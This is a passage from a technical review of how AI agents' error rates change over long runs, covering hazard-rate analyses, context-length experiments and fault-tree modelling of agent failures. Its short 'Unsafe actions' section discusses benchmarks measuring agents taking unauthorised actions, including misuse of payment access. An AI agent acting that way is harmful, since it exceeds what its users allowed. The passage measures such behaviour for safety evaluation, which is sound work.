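| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

In TH1.0, GPT-5's estimate from runs in different batches is 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. The results are less clear in the newer release, TH1.1. When Zhao uses only the tasks with measured human times, no frontier model's interval lies entirely below 1. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median of 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times. Both subsets have higher medians than the full set, so combining the two kinds of task may create part of the apparent rise. Zhao names errors in the human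 times and the mix of tasks as possible explanations but cannot confirm either.

Another analysis agrees with the overall estimate, but it uses the same runs, so it isn't a replication. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. A constant hazard within tasks would make this ratio 4, and the smaller ratio corresponds to a 1/k of about 0.6.

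### The assumptions behind a rising hazard

The conclusion that the hazard rises does not depend on the Weibull form, but it needs several other assumptions:

- A long task behaves like a short one continued. The first hour of a four-hour task has to carry the same risk as a one-hour task of the same frailty. No agent in the data attempted one task at several lengths, so the data cannot test this.
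- Once the difficulty of a task is fixed, its runs succeed or fail independently.
- The spread of frailty is the same for short and long tasks.
- The pooled one-success curve is log-logistic.
- The choice of which tasks to include or rerun does not distort the shift, and neither does any change in the kinds of task with length.

Correlation between runs is the most obvious danger, because anything that makes runs agree looks like a rising hazard. Runs launched together may share a faulty server, or the model may produce nearly the same output each time. Zhao compares runs from different batches, separated by gaps of at least an hour in starting times, which removes the correlation from shared servers but not from repeated outputs. The leftover correlation would have to be at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and 0.57 in TH1.0 to bring a frontier model's estimate up to 1. Zhao also checked directly for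 extra correlation within batches and found no clear sign of it, but the interval for the frontier models in TH1.0 runs from −0.43 to 0.82.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found casts doubt on the log-logistic curve and on the idea that frailty has the same spread at every task length. Removing all tasks under 8 minutes changes Zhao's counts only slightly, to 4 of 5 and 9 of 10, but part of the flat stretch remains. Random error in the human times would have the opposite effect, making the estimated rise less steep than the true one.

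The most important assumption is that a long task starts out like a short one and then goes on for longer, but METR's rules for choosing tasks make this doubtful. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task in the suite is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. The first hour of such a task may have little in common with a task that a human finishes in an hour.

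Without this assumption, k describes how difficulty grows from one task to another. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant during each run but twice as high on tasks that are twice as long. The cumulative hazard for a whole task then grows as t², so the repeated-run test gives k = 2 even though the hazard never rises during a run. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit this account as well as one in which errors compound.

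The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao does not correct for the large number of intervals tested. Zhao reports checking the proofs and results, but states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The shift is easy to verify by hand, but the estimates depend on the code, which is public. The latest agents in the data, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, date from early 2026, and newer ones exist. Adding stronger agents to the same suite would not help much, because METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

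Zhao proposes giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length. If some runs also started with an error already in the work, the results could separate the effects of differences in difficulty, compounding errors and recovery. Experiments that score a long run step by step already do part of this.

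## Step-by-step measurements of errors in long AI runs

An experimenter can test whether an agent becomes less reliable during a run by scoring every step instead of only the final result. Unlike horizon curves, this method does not compare different tasks of different lengths. But as a run continues, the agent completes more steps and its context (the text it receives as input) grows. The context may also contain more of the agent's own errors, and the later steps may be harder. Any of these could raise the error rate, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the others fixed.

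A hazard rate covers only the runs that have not yet failed, whereas accuracy at a given step covers all runs, including those that failed earlier. Accuracy can therefore fall from step to step even if the hazard rate is constant.

### The effect of an agent's own errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In every turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without intermediate reasoning.

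All but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. If accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, half of the runs would last 69 turns. This comparison overstates the decline in accuracy because the first turn is unusually easy. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. In later turns, it has to add to totals further from zero, typically about 570 away after 100 turns.

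To find out why accuracy declines, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. If every earlier answer is correct, a loss of accuracy by turn 100 cannot come from earlier mistakes. They attribute this loss to the longer context, although the larger totals may contribute. Raising the share of errors at a fixed turn shows the effect of the errors.

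Both effects appeared in the smaller models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of injected errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a language model tends to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

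Self-conditioning cannot cause the first error in a run, because the history before it contains no errors. If a single error counts as the failure of a basic event, self-conditioning therefore does not affect that event's hazard rate. It matters if the system fails only after several errors, or if a check might catch an error and let the run continue.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in their context. The software also removes earlier reasoning from the context, which may help because the model then works out each turn afresh. Limiting the context to the most recent turns helped a Gemma model without thinking,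 but this works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Instructions to recheck earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context.

Thinking may not protect a model in every setting. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem together with a wrong answer to it, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They report performance losses of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a limited allowance for thinking. The wrong answer is easier to copy here than in the running-sum task, because the model is solving the same problem rather than finding a total that changes every turn. In small open models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least a further 14%. Training on conversations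 with deliberate mistakes reduced the effect considerably.

Other evidence from recent models is harder to interpret. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of benchmark questions in one continuous conversation and models the right and wrong answers as a process with hidden states. Errors may cluster because of self-conditioning or because several hard questions happen to appear close together. Asking the same questions in separate conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

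Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled it. They made these judgements manually, without a corrected history for comparison, so it is unclear whether an agent repeated an unsuccessful action because its earlier attempts influenced it or because it did not know what else to try.

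### Later steps that are harder

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured hazard rates directly over runs of 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received a record with a four-character code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had received, copy the code in capitals and add the numbers. If the code had appeared earlier in the run, it had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. The model's own answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the experiment 20 times on each of two machines.

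Of the task's three parts, the counter made no error in 8,000 steps on either machine. Copying and adding failed at 0.0037 to 0.0049 per step throughout the run on the first machine. This rate showed no clear trend, although the data do not rule out a doubling. The hazard rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it, and the figures were almost the same on the other machine. Differences between runs (frailty) could not have produced this rise, because they make a pooled hazard rate fall.

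Serval placed duplicates at several distances from the original record, and the longest distances can occur only late in a run, so what looks like wear-out here may be an effect of distance. The table shows all duplicate-recognition errors on the first machine, including those after a run's first error.

| Type of record | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
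| Duplicate from 150 steps earlier | – | 20 of 80 |
| Duplicate from 300 steps earlier | – | 8 of 80 |
| New code | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

At equal distance, the error rate did not rise. Part of the apparent ageing therefore comes from the test, whose questions get harder later on. A pump would also appear to age if an engineer raised the pressure halfway through its test.

Recall distance cannot explain 39 of the 71 late errors, which are false alarms on new codes. New codes also become harder to recognise during a run, since at step 300 the model has to distinguish each one from about three times as many earlier codes as at step 100. But the context is also longer by then, and Serval's design does not separate these causes.

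Self-conditioning is unlikely to explain the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps before the first error of any kind, the rate of duplicate-recognition errors still rose after step 200 on both machines. The first machine had 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. The other had 2 in 2,612 and 5 in 414. Serval chose this check after seeing the data, and the counts are small.

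If any error ends the run, the three parts of the task act like inputs to an OR gate. Over the first 200 steps, errors in copying and adding are about twice as frequent as errors in recognising duplicates. At a constant rate of 0.0043 per step, copying and adding errors alone would end half of the runs by step 161. A constant hazard therefore describes a short run fairly well, even though one part of the task becomes less reliable later.

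The increase may also be specific to a small model. After step 173, the hazard rate for duplicates was 0.013 per step for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.0016 for the one with 14 billion and 0.0005 for the one with 32 billion. The two larger models made too few errors to show whether their rates were rising. All the results come from one artificial task in French and a compressed version of each model. Serval also chose the comparison at step 200 after looking at three of the 20 runs, although the result held in the other 17 and on the other machine.

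### Why context length is a poor clock

In a separate test, Serval inserted extra text before every record. The text did not stay in the history, so it lengthened the context only slightly. The table gives the results for the second machine.

| Text before each record | Context at step 100 (tokens) | Runs with a counter error | Counter hazard per step | Duplicate hazard per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
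| None | 5,861 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| List of codes so far | 6,250 | 20 of 20 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| Irrelevant text | 6,668 | 20 of 20 | 0.0071 | 0.0048 |

Inserting text that made the context only 7% longer caused the counter to fail in every run. Without the inserted text, the counter never failed in 400 steps, even though the context had grown several times longer by then. The shorter of the two inserted texts also did more harm, although this difference did not pass Serval's strictest statistical test. A failure rate that depends only on the number of tokens could not produce these results. The list of codes appears to have helped the model recognise duplicates while disrupting the counter, so the same change to the context can have opposite effects on different parts of a task.

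In a further experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own counter values in the history to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong value. When each later message began with the correct value, all 20 runs returned to the right count, usually within one step. Repeating the correct value also helped when irrelevant text preceded every record. None of 20 runs had a counter error over 200 steps, compared with 15 without the reminder and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which Serval could test it, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. The correct value came from the experimenter's software, which a working agent may not have.

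In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effects of context length and the number of steps. The nine models range from 1.2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion and include the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of the four tasks, the agent carries out a list of operations, such as updates to several account balances. It receives them one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single turn.

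Success declined fastest with the shortened history, where each doubling of the number of operations halved the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). With the full history or a single turn, each doubling cut the odds by about a third. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. However, shortening the history can remove information that the agent needs. In the running-sum task, where the agent needed only the latest total, a shorter history improved accuracy. Mittal's result is a good reason to be careful about deleting parts of an agent's context, but it does not show that long contexts are harmless.

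### Falling accuracy and the first failure

Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, because average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This conclusion does not follow, because accuracy can fall even when the hazard is constant. If an agent makes its first error at a constant rate of 5% per step and never recovers, its average accuracy in a 30-step run is 0.76 over the first ten steps and 0.27 over the last ten.

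According to Mittal, agents rarely recover after an error. If they never did, the published accuracies would instead imply a falling hazard. On average, 42% of runs would have failed during the first third, but only about a quarter of the remaining runs would fail between then and the last third. Pooling nine models of very different ability would produce this pattern. Mittal has released the individual runs, so other researchers can calculate the rate of first errors for each model and task.

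The study's projections also don't match its average reliability of 0.61 per step. From that average, Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 for tasks of 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. A success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps requires a reliability of 0.90 per step, and 0.24 over 100 steps requires 0.986, so no single value gives both. Mittal may have calculated a curve for each model and task and then averaged the curves, which would again mix easy and hard cases.

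### Longer versions of a repetitive task

In METR's data, a long task may have little in common with a short one from the start. Tasks that repeat one operation avoid this weakness. In Mittal's fourth task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links, and each tool call reveals only the next link, so a chain of 16 links begins much like a chain of 8. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length of the chain would square the success rate.

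| Model | Success with 8 links | Predicted for 16 links | Observed with 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

For the three large open models, success fell faster than a constant hazard predicts, which is better evidence of a rising hazard than the average accuracies are. But the samples seem small, because every success rate matches a whole number of successes in 15 runs. Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded on 7% of chains with 4 links and 33% of those with 16, which no hazard rate can produce, because an agent must pass the fourth link to reach the sixteenth.

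Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a similar decline in tasks such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. In leading language models, the probability of a fully correct answer fell faster than exponentially with the length of the string and collapsed near a characteristic length. This suggests that the risk of an error at each letter rises as the model writes. However, a longer string is also a longer input, which may raise the risk from the first letter onwards.

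The collapse comes much later in stronger models. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the hazard was constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error per 10,000 steps, but one point on the curve is not enough to tell whether it was. Newer models may perform better.

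### Runs that fail early

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received two. About 17% of runs ended early, including 6.2% at the first step. Among runs that continued past the first step, the hazard rate averaged less than 0.7% per step.

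This resembles the failure pattern of a batch of components with early defects. Frailty may again explain it, because Bogdanov and colleagues varied the instructions. For example, asking the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step by 8.65.

The shape of the hazard rate also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazard rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had both early and late failures. A single hazard shape for all agents would be wrong even on this one task. The rules allowed agents to take the marshmallow, so these hazard rates describe how long an agent keeps waiting, not how often it makes mistakes.

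Serval's largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed a related pattern. Of 20 runs, 5 had at least one error within 25 steps and 6 had none in 400. If the hazard were constant, with a median of 100 steps (the value from Serval's preliminary runs), about 3 runs would have an error within 25 steps and about 1 would have none in 400. The sample is too small to establish that the hazard falls over time, but early and late failures may need separate explanations.

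### Agents with realistic tools

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model attempted each task three times. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which removes differences in model ability and average task difficulty.

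For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs used. After a call to a tool outside this list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be outside it. Successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in their use of the listed tools during the first half, but they did by the three-quarter mark. Lee interprets this as gradual drift in which each deviation makes another more likely.

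Other explanations also fit the data. Agents often call the same tool several times in a row, so unusual calls would cluster even if they did no harm. An agent may also turn to unusual tools because something has already gone wrong. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the poorest match at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. An experiment that restarted them would be a stronger test.

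*Beyond pass@1* compares tasks of different lengths, using 23,392 runs of ten open models on 396 tasks. The partial-credit score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a human the same time need 15 to 25. The number of actions may therefore be a better measure of task length than human time, although the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

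*Beyond pass@1* claims that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, but this result depends on how task length is measured. The calculation treats tasks of 5 to 30 minutes as twice as long as those of up to 5 minutes, although they are seven times as long by the midpoints of these ranges. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the short tasks, so a constant hazard in human time would predict 14% for the longer group. It actually succeeded on 48%, so success fell more slowly than predicted.

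Runs on the longest tasks also failed earlier. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. *Beyond pass@1* attributes this to errors that lead to further errors, but the cause could equally be that long tasks are harder at the start.

### Unsafe actions

For safety, the relevant failure may be an unauthorised action instead of a wrong answer. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests office agents in simulated workspaces and finds that the rate of unsafe actions is 10.4 percentage points higher on tasks involving several services than on tasks involving one. This comparison is between types of task, so it does not show how the rate changes with the number of elapsed steps or the length of the context.

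A higher rate on complex tasks need not mean that an agent becomes less safe as it continues. If each action had a constant 1% chance of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe action would be 9.6% over ten actions and 18.2% over twenty. To estimate a hazard rate, an evaluator would have to record when the first unsafe action occurs and how many runs reach each step without one. The hazard rate can also jump without any ageing when an agent gains new opportunities to act unsafely. For example, an agent that gains access to a payment system only at step 50 cannot misuse it earlier.

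### Causes that remain mixed

Unlike a bearing, which wears out because its material changes, a language model normally keeps the same weights throughout a run. Elapsed steps can therefore affect its behavior only by changing its context or its surroundings, such as files the agent has edited. The practical question is which of these changes raise the risk of error.

Injected histories isolate the effect of earlier errors, and Serval's comparison at equal distances isolates one way later steps become harder. The effect of context length is more difficult to isolate in a long run because each step usually adds both text and information to keep track of. Serval cites earlier work in which length alone lowered accuracy, even when the extra text was blank space, but those tests did not follow an agent through hundreds of steps.

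A variation on Serval's task could separate some of the remaining causes. One group of runs would use many different codes and another would repeat a few, with the same number of steps and amount of text. If false alarms rose only with many codes, the cause would be the growing number of items to remember. If they rose equally in both groups, context length would be the more likely cause. Starting a fresh model at step 300 with a correct history would also show whether errors in the original model's history had contributed.

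## Choosing a failure-time model for an AI agent in a fault tree

An agent's failure rate may change during a run because earlier errors cause new ones, the context grows, or the later steps are harder. It may also only appear to change, because some tasks are harder than others. Each explanation requires a different model, and the choice matters most when one agent backs up another. A replacement with an empty context helps if the long context caused the failure, but not if the task is hard.

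### Errors that lead to further errors

Suppose an agent can survive one error but not two. With self-conditioning, its error rate rises once its context contains an error. One extra state is enough to represent this. The agent moves from "no errors" to "one error" at rate a, and from there to "failed" at rate b. Both rates depend only on the current state, so the model is still a Markov chain, but the time to failure is no longer exponential. If a and b differ,

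F(t) = 1 − (b exp(−at) − a exp(−bt)) / (b − a).

Take a = 0.01 and b = 0.05 per step, which are illustrative values and not measurements. The agent then fails within 100 steps with probability 0.542. If the first error had no effect on the second, so that both rates were 0.01, the probability would be 0.264. (The formula treats steps as continuous time. Counting in whole steps changes 0.542 to 0.544.)

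The hazard rate starts at zero, reaches 0.0038 per step by step 10 and levels off near 0.01 by step 100. An exponential distribution with the same mean, 120 steps, is close at 100 steps, where it gives a 0.565 probability of failure. At 10 steps it gives 0.080, about four times the correct 0.021. The time to a second error is not exponential even when the first and second errors occur at the same rate, so the model needs the extra state whenever an agent can survive its first error, with or without self-conditioning.

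With the extra state, the model can also include the correction of errors before they cause a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In many failed runs, there was therefore still time to correct the error before the failure. If the agent in the example corrected an outstanding error at a rate of 0.05 per step, its probability of failing within 100 steps would fall from 0.542 to 0.349. The percentages above are not enough to estimate this rate, because they describe only failed runs, and many errors that agents correct in time will be in successful ones.

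An error in a file or transcript remains there when another agent takes over the work. A spare agent that takes over the same transcript therefore starts in the "one error" state, so it isn't as good as new even if it has never run before.

When nobody can count the errors as they happen, hidden states can be inferred from a sequence of right and wrong answers, as in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reading questions, the paper finds three states with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, lasting 45, 21 and 16 questions on average. The number of questions until the first wrong answer then has a discrete phase-type distribution, which a fault tree could use. But the evidence for these states is weak. Using three states instead of one improves the log score on later answers only from −72.4 to −72.2, and a single state predicts better for Claude's coding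 answers and GPT-5.2's reading answers. Shuffling Claude's reading answers, which should destroy any effect of their order, hardly changed the estimated reliability or its uncertainty.

### When the context is the clock

If an agent's failure rate grows with its context, the model must track elapsed time. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one possible mechanism is that agents forget earlier instructions or lose track of their objective as the context window fills. The right model depends on what happens to the context between subtasks.

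If each subtask starts with a fresh context, the agent's risk of failure depends on the time since the subtask began, which is the time in state, so a semi-Markov model fits. If the context carries over, it acts like a component's age, and a semi-Markov model would wrongly treat the agent as new at each subtask. If software summarises or cuts the context, the reset may be partial, like a repair that removes only some of a component's wear.

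Suppose an agent's hazard rate is proportional to the number of steps since its context was last empty. Its job consists of four 50-step subtasks, and an agent that starts a subtask with an empty context fails it with probability 0.05.

| Between subtasks | Probability of failing the job |
|---|---|
| The context starts afresh | 0.185 |
| A summary halves the agent's effective age | 0.345 |
| The whole context carries over | 0.560 |

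A semi-Markov model that restarts the clock at each subtask gives 0.185 in all three cases. The middle row is also optimistic because it leaves out any harm a summary might do. In Mittal's experiments, agents with a shortened history did worse, perhaps because they had lost information they needed. Halving the text doesn't necessarily halve the risk either, since Serval found that a small amount of inserted text could do more harm than hundreds of steps of ordinary history. An engineer can estimate the reset by comparing the error rates of three agents at the same point in the task: one whose history has just been summarized, a fresh one, and one with the full context.

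The effect of starting a new session also needs to be measured. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* carries the hidden state forward within a session and draws a new one, with equal probabilities, when a session begins. With the success rates above, the first answer of a new session would be right only 59% of the time, compared with an estimated reliability of 89% for the same questions in the continuing session. There is no obvious reason for a fresh context to be so much worse, so equal probabilities probably describe a reset poorly. The first answers from many separate sessions would give better estimates of these probabilities.

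Unlike a pump's age, an agent's age can be counted in whole steps, and software usually limits how many it can take. *Reliability inference for semi-Markov models based on multiple trajectories* (2026) turns a semi-Markov process into an ordinary Markov chain by including the time since entering the current state in the state itself. The same method works for an agent's age. An agent limited to 200 steps needs at most 200 working states, one for each step since its context was last empty, and each state can have its own measured failure probability. This removes the phase-type fit and its errors in the early part of the curve. However, two such agents running together at different ages need up to 40,000 states (200 × 200). Logs also provide no estimate of the failure rate after the last observed step, so runs that stop at step 200 can't be used to estimate the rate at step 300.

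If steps get harder as the task goes on, the failure rate depends on the position in the task, whichever agent is working, so the model needs another clock, system time. Serval's failure rate for recognising duplicates is 0.0019 per step before step 200 and 0.011 after it. Suppose a spare agent takes over at step 200 with all the information it needs and works until step 300. If the rate rose because the first agent's context was long, the spare starts at the lower rate and fails with probability 0.17, compared with 0.67 if the later steps are harder.

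### Difficulty shared by every agent

An AI agent's failure rate varies from task to task (frailty), so its hazard falls with time when tasks are pooled. For one agent, a hyperexponential distribution, which is a mixture of exponentials, can reproduce this. If several agents work on the same task, giving each its own hyperexponential distribution is not enough, because the shared task makes their failure times dependent.

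Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent fails with probability 0.01 on an easy task and 0.5 on a hard one. One agent then fails on 25.5% of tasks. An AND gate that treats two such agents as independent gives a probability of 0.255², or about 0.065, that both fail. But both fail with probability 0.0001 on an easy task and 0.25 on a hard one, so the correct probability is the average of these, about 0.125.

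The model omits the dependence between the agents, and no lifetime distribution for a single agent can correct this. The AND gate already has the right failure probability for each agent, and any distribution with that probability gives the same product. As with a component that feeds several gates, the analyst can split on the shared factor, solving the tree once for easy tasks and once for hard ones and averaging the results. This also works for dynamic trees, and it requires one extra solution per level of difficulty instead of multiplying the number of states.

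Engineers often model failures with a shared cause using a beta factor, which assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failure probability to an event that makes all the components fail at once. In this example, a fraction of 38% gives the correct result for two agents but not for three.

| Event | Independent agents | Beta factor fitted to pairs | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents both fail | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
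| Three agents all fail | 0.017 | 0.102 | 0.063 |
| At least two of three fail | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.250 |

The last row is the failure probability of a majority vote. A vote among three agents is hardly better than a single agent, which fails with probability 0.255, because on hard tasks both fail half the time. The beta factor does not account for this, since a hard task makes each agent more likely to fail without making them all fail together.

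To check for this problem, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests comparing how often repeated runs all succeed with how often they would if they were independent. In the example, two runs both succeed on 61.5% of tasks, compared with 0.745², or 55.5%, under independence. The difference of 0.060 is the variance of the success probability across tasks. Adding it to 0.065, the probability that both copies fail under independence, gives the correct 0.125, so repeated runs of one agent are enough to correct the estimate for two copies of it. If the agents use different models, the engineer has to compare their results on the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

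Lee sorts model-task pairs by whether repeated runs always succeed, always fail or have mixed results, and argues that consistent failures require a better model. In a fault tree, a second copy of the same agent helps only in the mixed cases.

### Steps, tokens, hours or human time

If an agent fails at each step with the same probability p, it survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its failure time then has a geometric distribution, the only memoryless distribution on whole steps, as the exponential is in continuous time. An agent that has survived m steps will survive another n with probability (1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ/(1 − p)ᵐ = (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as a new one. *Beyond pass@1* uses the geometric distribution as the baseline for judging whether reliability falls unusually fast.

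An agent whose failure time is memoryless when measured in steps may not be memoryless when measured in hours. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its steps, and a step takes 10 seconds early in the run and 20 seconds once the context is long. Its failure rate drops from 3.6 to 1.8 per hour, although its chance of failing at each step has not changed. If errors come from decisions and tool calls, analysts should therefore estimate the failure rate per step, and convert it to an hourly rate only to combine the agent with parts such as servers, whose failure rates are per hour. The conversion has to account for any systematic variation in step length.

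Tokens are the natural unit for a limit on context length, but they are a poor time scale for errors if some text does far more harm than other text of the same length. The time a human would need is useful for comparing tasks, but it doesn't measure an agent's progress through a run. *Beyond pass@1* found that tasks of the same human length can need very different numbers of tool calls. With a 1% chance of failure on each call, an agent would fail 6% of tasks with 6 calls and 18% of those with 20, so a constant rate per call would give very different failure rates per human hour.

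If every task starts with a fresh context, the simplest unit of time is often a whole task. In the example of shared difficulty, both agents fail together on 12.5% of tasks. If easy and hard tasks arrive in random order, the number of tasks until both fail together is geometric, even if the failure rate varies within a task. The probability that this happens at least once in ten tasks is 0.74, compared with 0.49 if the agents were independent. The geometric model no longer holds if hard tasks arrive in batches.

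### Published models of agent failures

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a model close to a fault tree. The pipeline it models looks up a chemical and reads its official hazard statements from a web page. Three agents, built on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read the same page, and the software keeps each statement that a majority of them report. A Bayesian network takes the place of a static fault tree and combines the agents' failures with those of the voting software.

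Tunctürk and colleagues' model gives each agent a probability of failing per task rather than a failure time, and states that probability as a range to reflect limited evidence. If the whole system fails on a task with probability θ, it completes N tasks without failure with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ, so the number of tasks until the first failure has a geometric distribution. This is a reasonable choice for short extraction tasks that each start afresh. It would not show when an agent fails during a long run, which is needed in a spare gate to calculate how long the replacement must last.

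| Configuration | Estimated failure probability per task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Majority vote, calculated from the separate agents | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Majority vote, estimated from the voted answers | 0.012 to 0.050 |

Voting protects against the weakest agent but is not clearly more reliable than the best agent alone. The system fails whenever the voting software fails, so its failure rate cannot be lower than the software's. If the software failed on 5% of tasks, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

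The test ran each agent ten times on each of only nine substances, and the results show that failures can depend strongly on the task. Qwen failed every run on three substances and none on the other six. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, it therefore failed 43% of the time. Two copies of it would also have failed together on 43% of those runs, compared with 18% if their failures were independent. Gemini's failures all came from one substance, which was not among Qwen's three. Different models may therefore have different weaknesses, but Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that the two models would have failed on different substances with probability 4/7 by chance alone.

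The beta factor that Tunctürk and colleagues use cannot represent the most important possible overlap, which is between Gemini's failures and Qwen's. It sets the probability of a shared-cause failure to a fraction of the failure probability of the strongest agent, GPT-5-mini, which hardly ever fails. Even when all of GPT-5-mini's failures are attributed to a shared cause, the upper estimate of the vote's failure probability rises only from 0.061 to 0.071, assuming perfect voting software. But Gemini failed seven of its ten runs on the substance it found difficult. If Qwen had also failed every run on that substance, the two would have outvoted GPT-5-mini in all seven.

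The network does not include the cause of the only wrong vote. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and Qwen omitted a statement. An accurate tree would need to include this fallback, in which the loss of one agent requires the other two to agree.

Other published models also use fixed probabilities or memoryless steps. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) gives each agent a probability of hallucinating by itself and each link a probability of passing a hallucination on. It combines them with a noisy-OR rule, under which an agent stays correct only if it makes no error itself and no link passes one to it. If an agent has a 5% risk of hallucinating by itself, and the only agent linked to it hallucinates 20% of the time and passes on half of its errors, the first agent's total risk is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 14.5%. The model is meant for estimates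 made before the agents interact, and it contains no failure times.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* models the course of a run as a Markov chain whose states are kinds of step, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, so the number of steps an agent spends in a state follows a geometric distribution. None of these models is a dynamic fault tree or a semi-Markov process. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) fits semi-Markov chains to traces of ordinary software, and its method could suit agents whose subtasks start afresh. The method assumes that the time spent in a state does not depend on the total elapsed time or the number of earlier jumps, which would be wrong for an agent whose context accumulates.

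### Testing the assumption on logs

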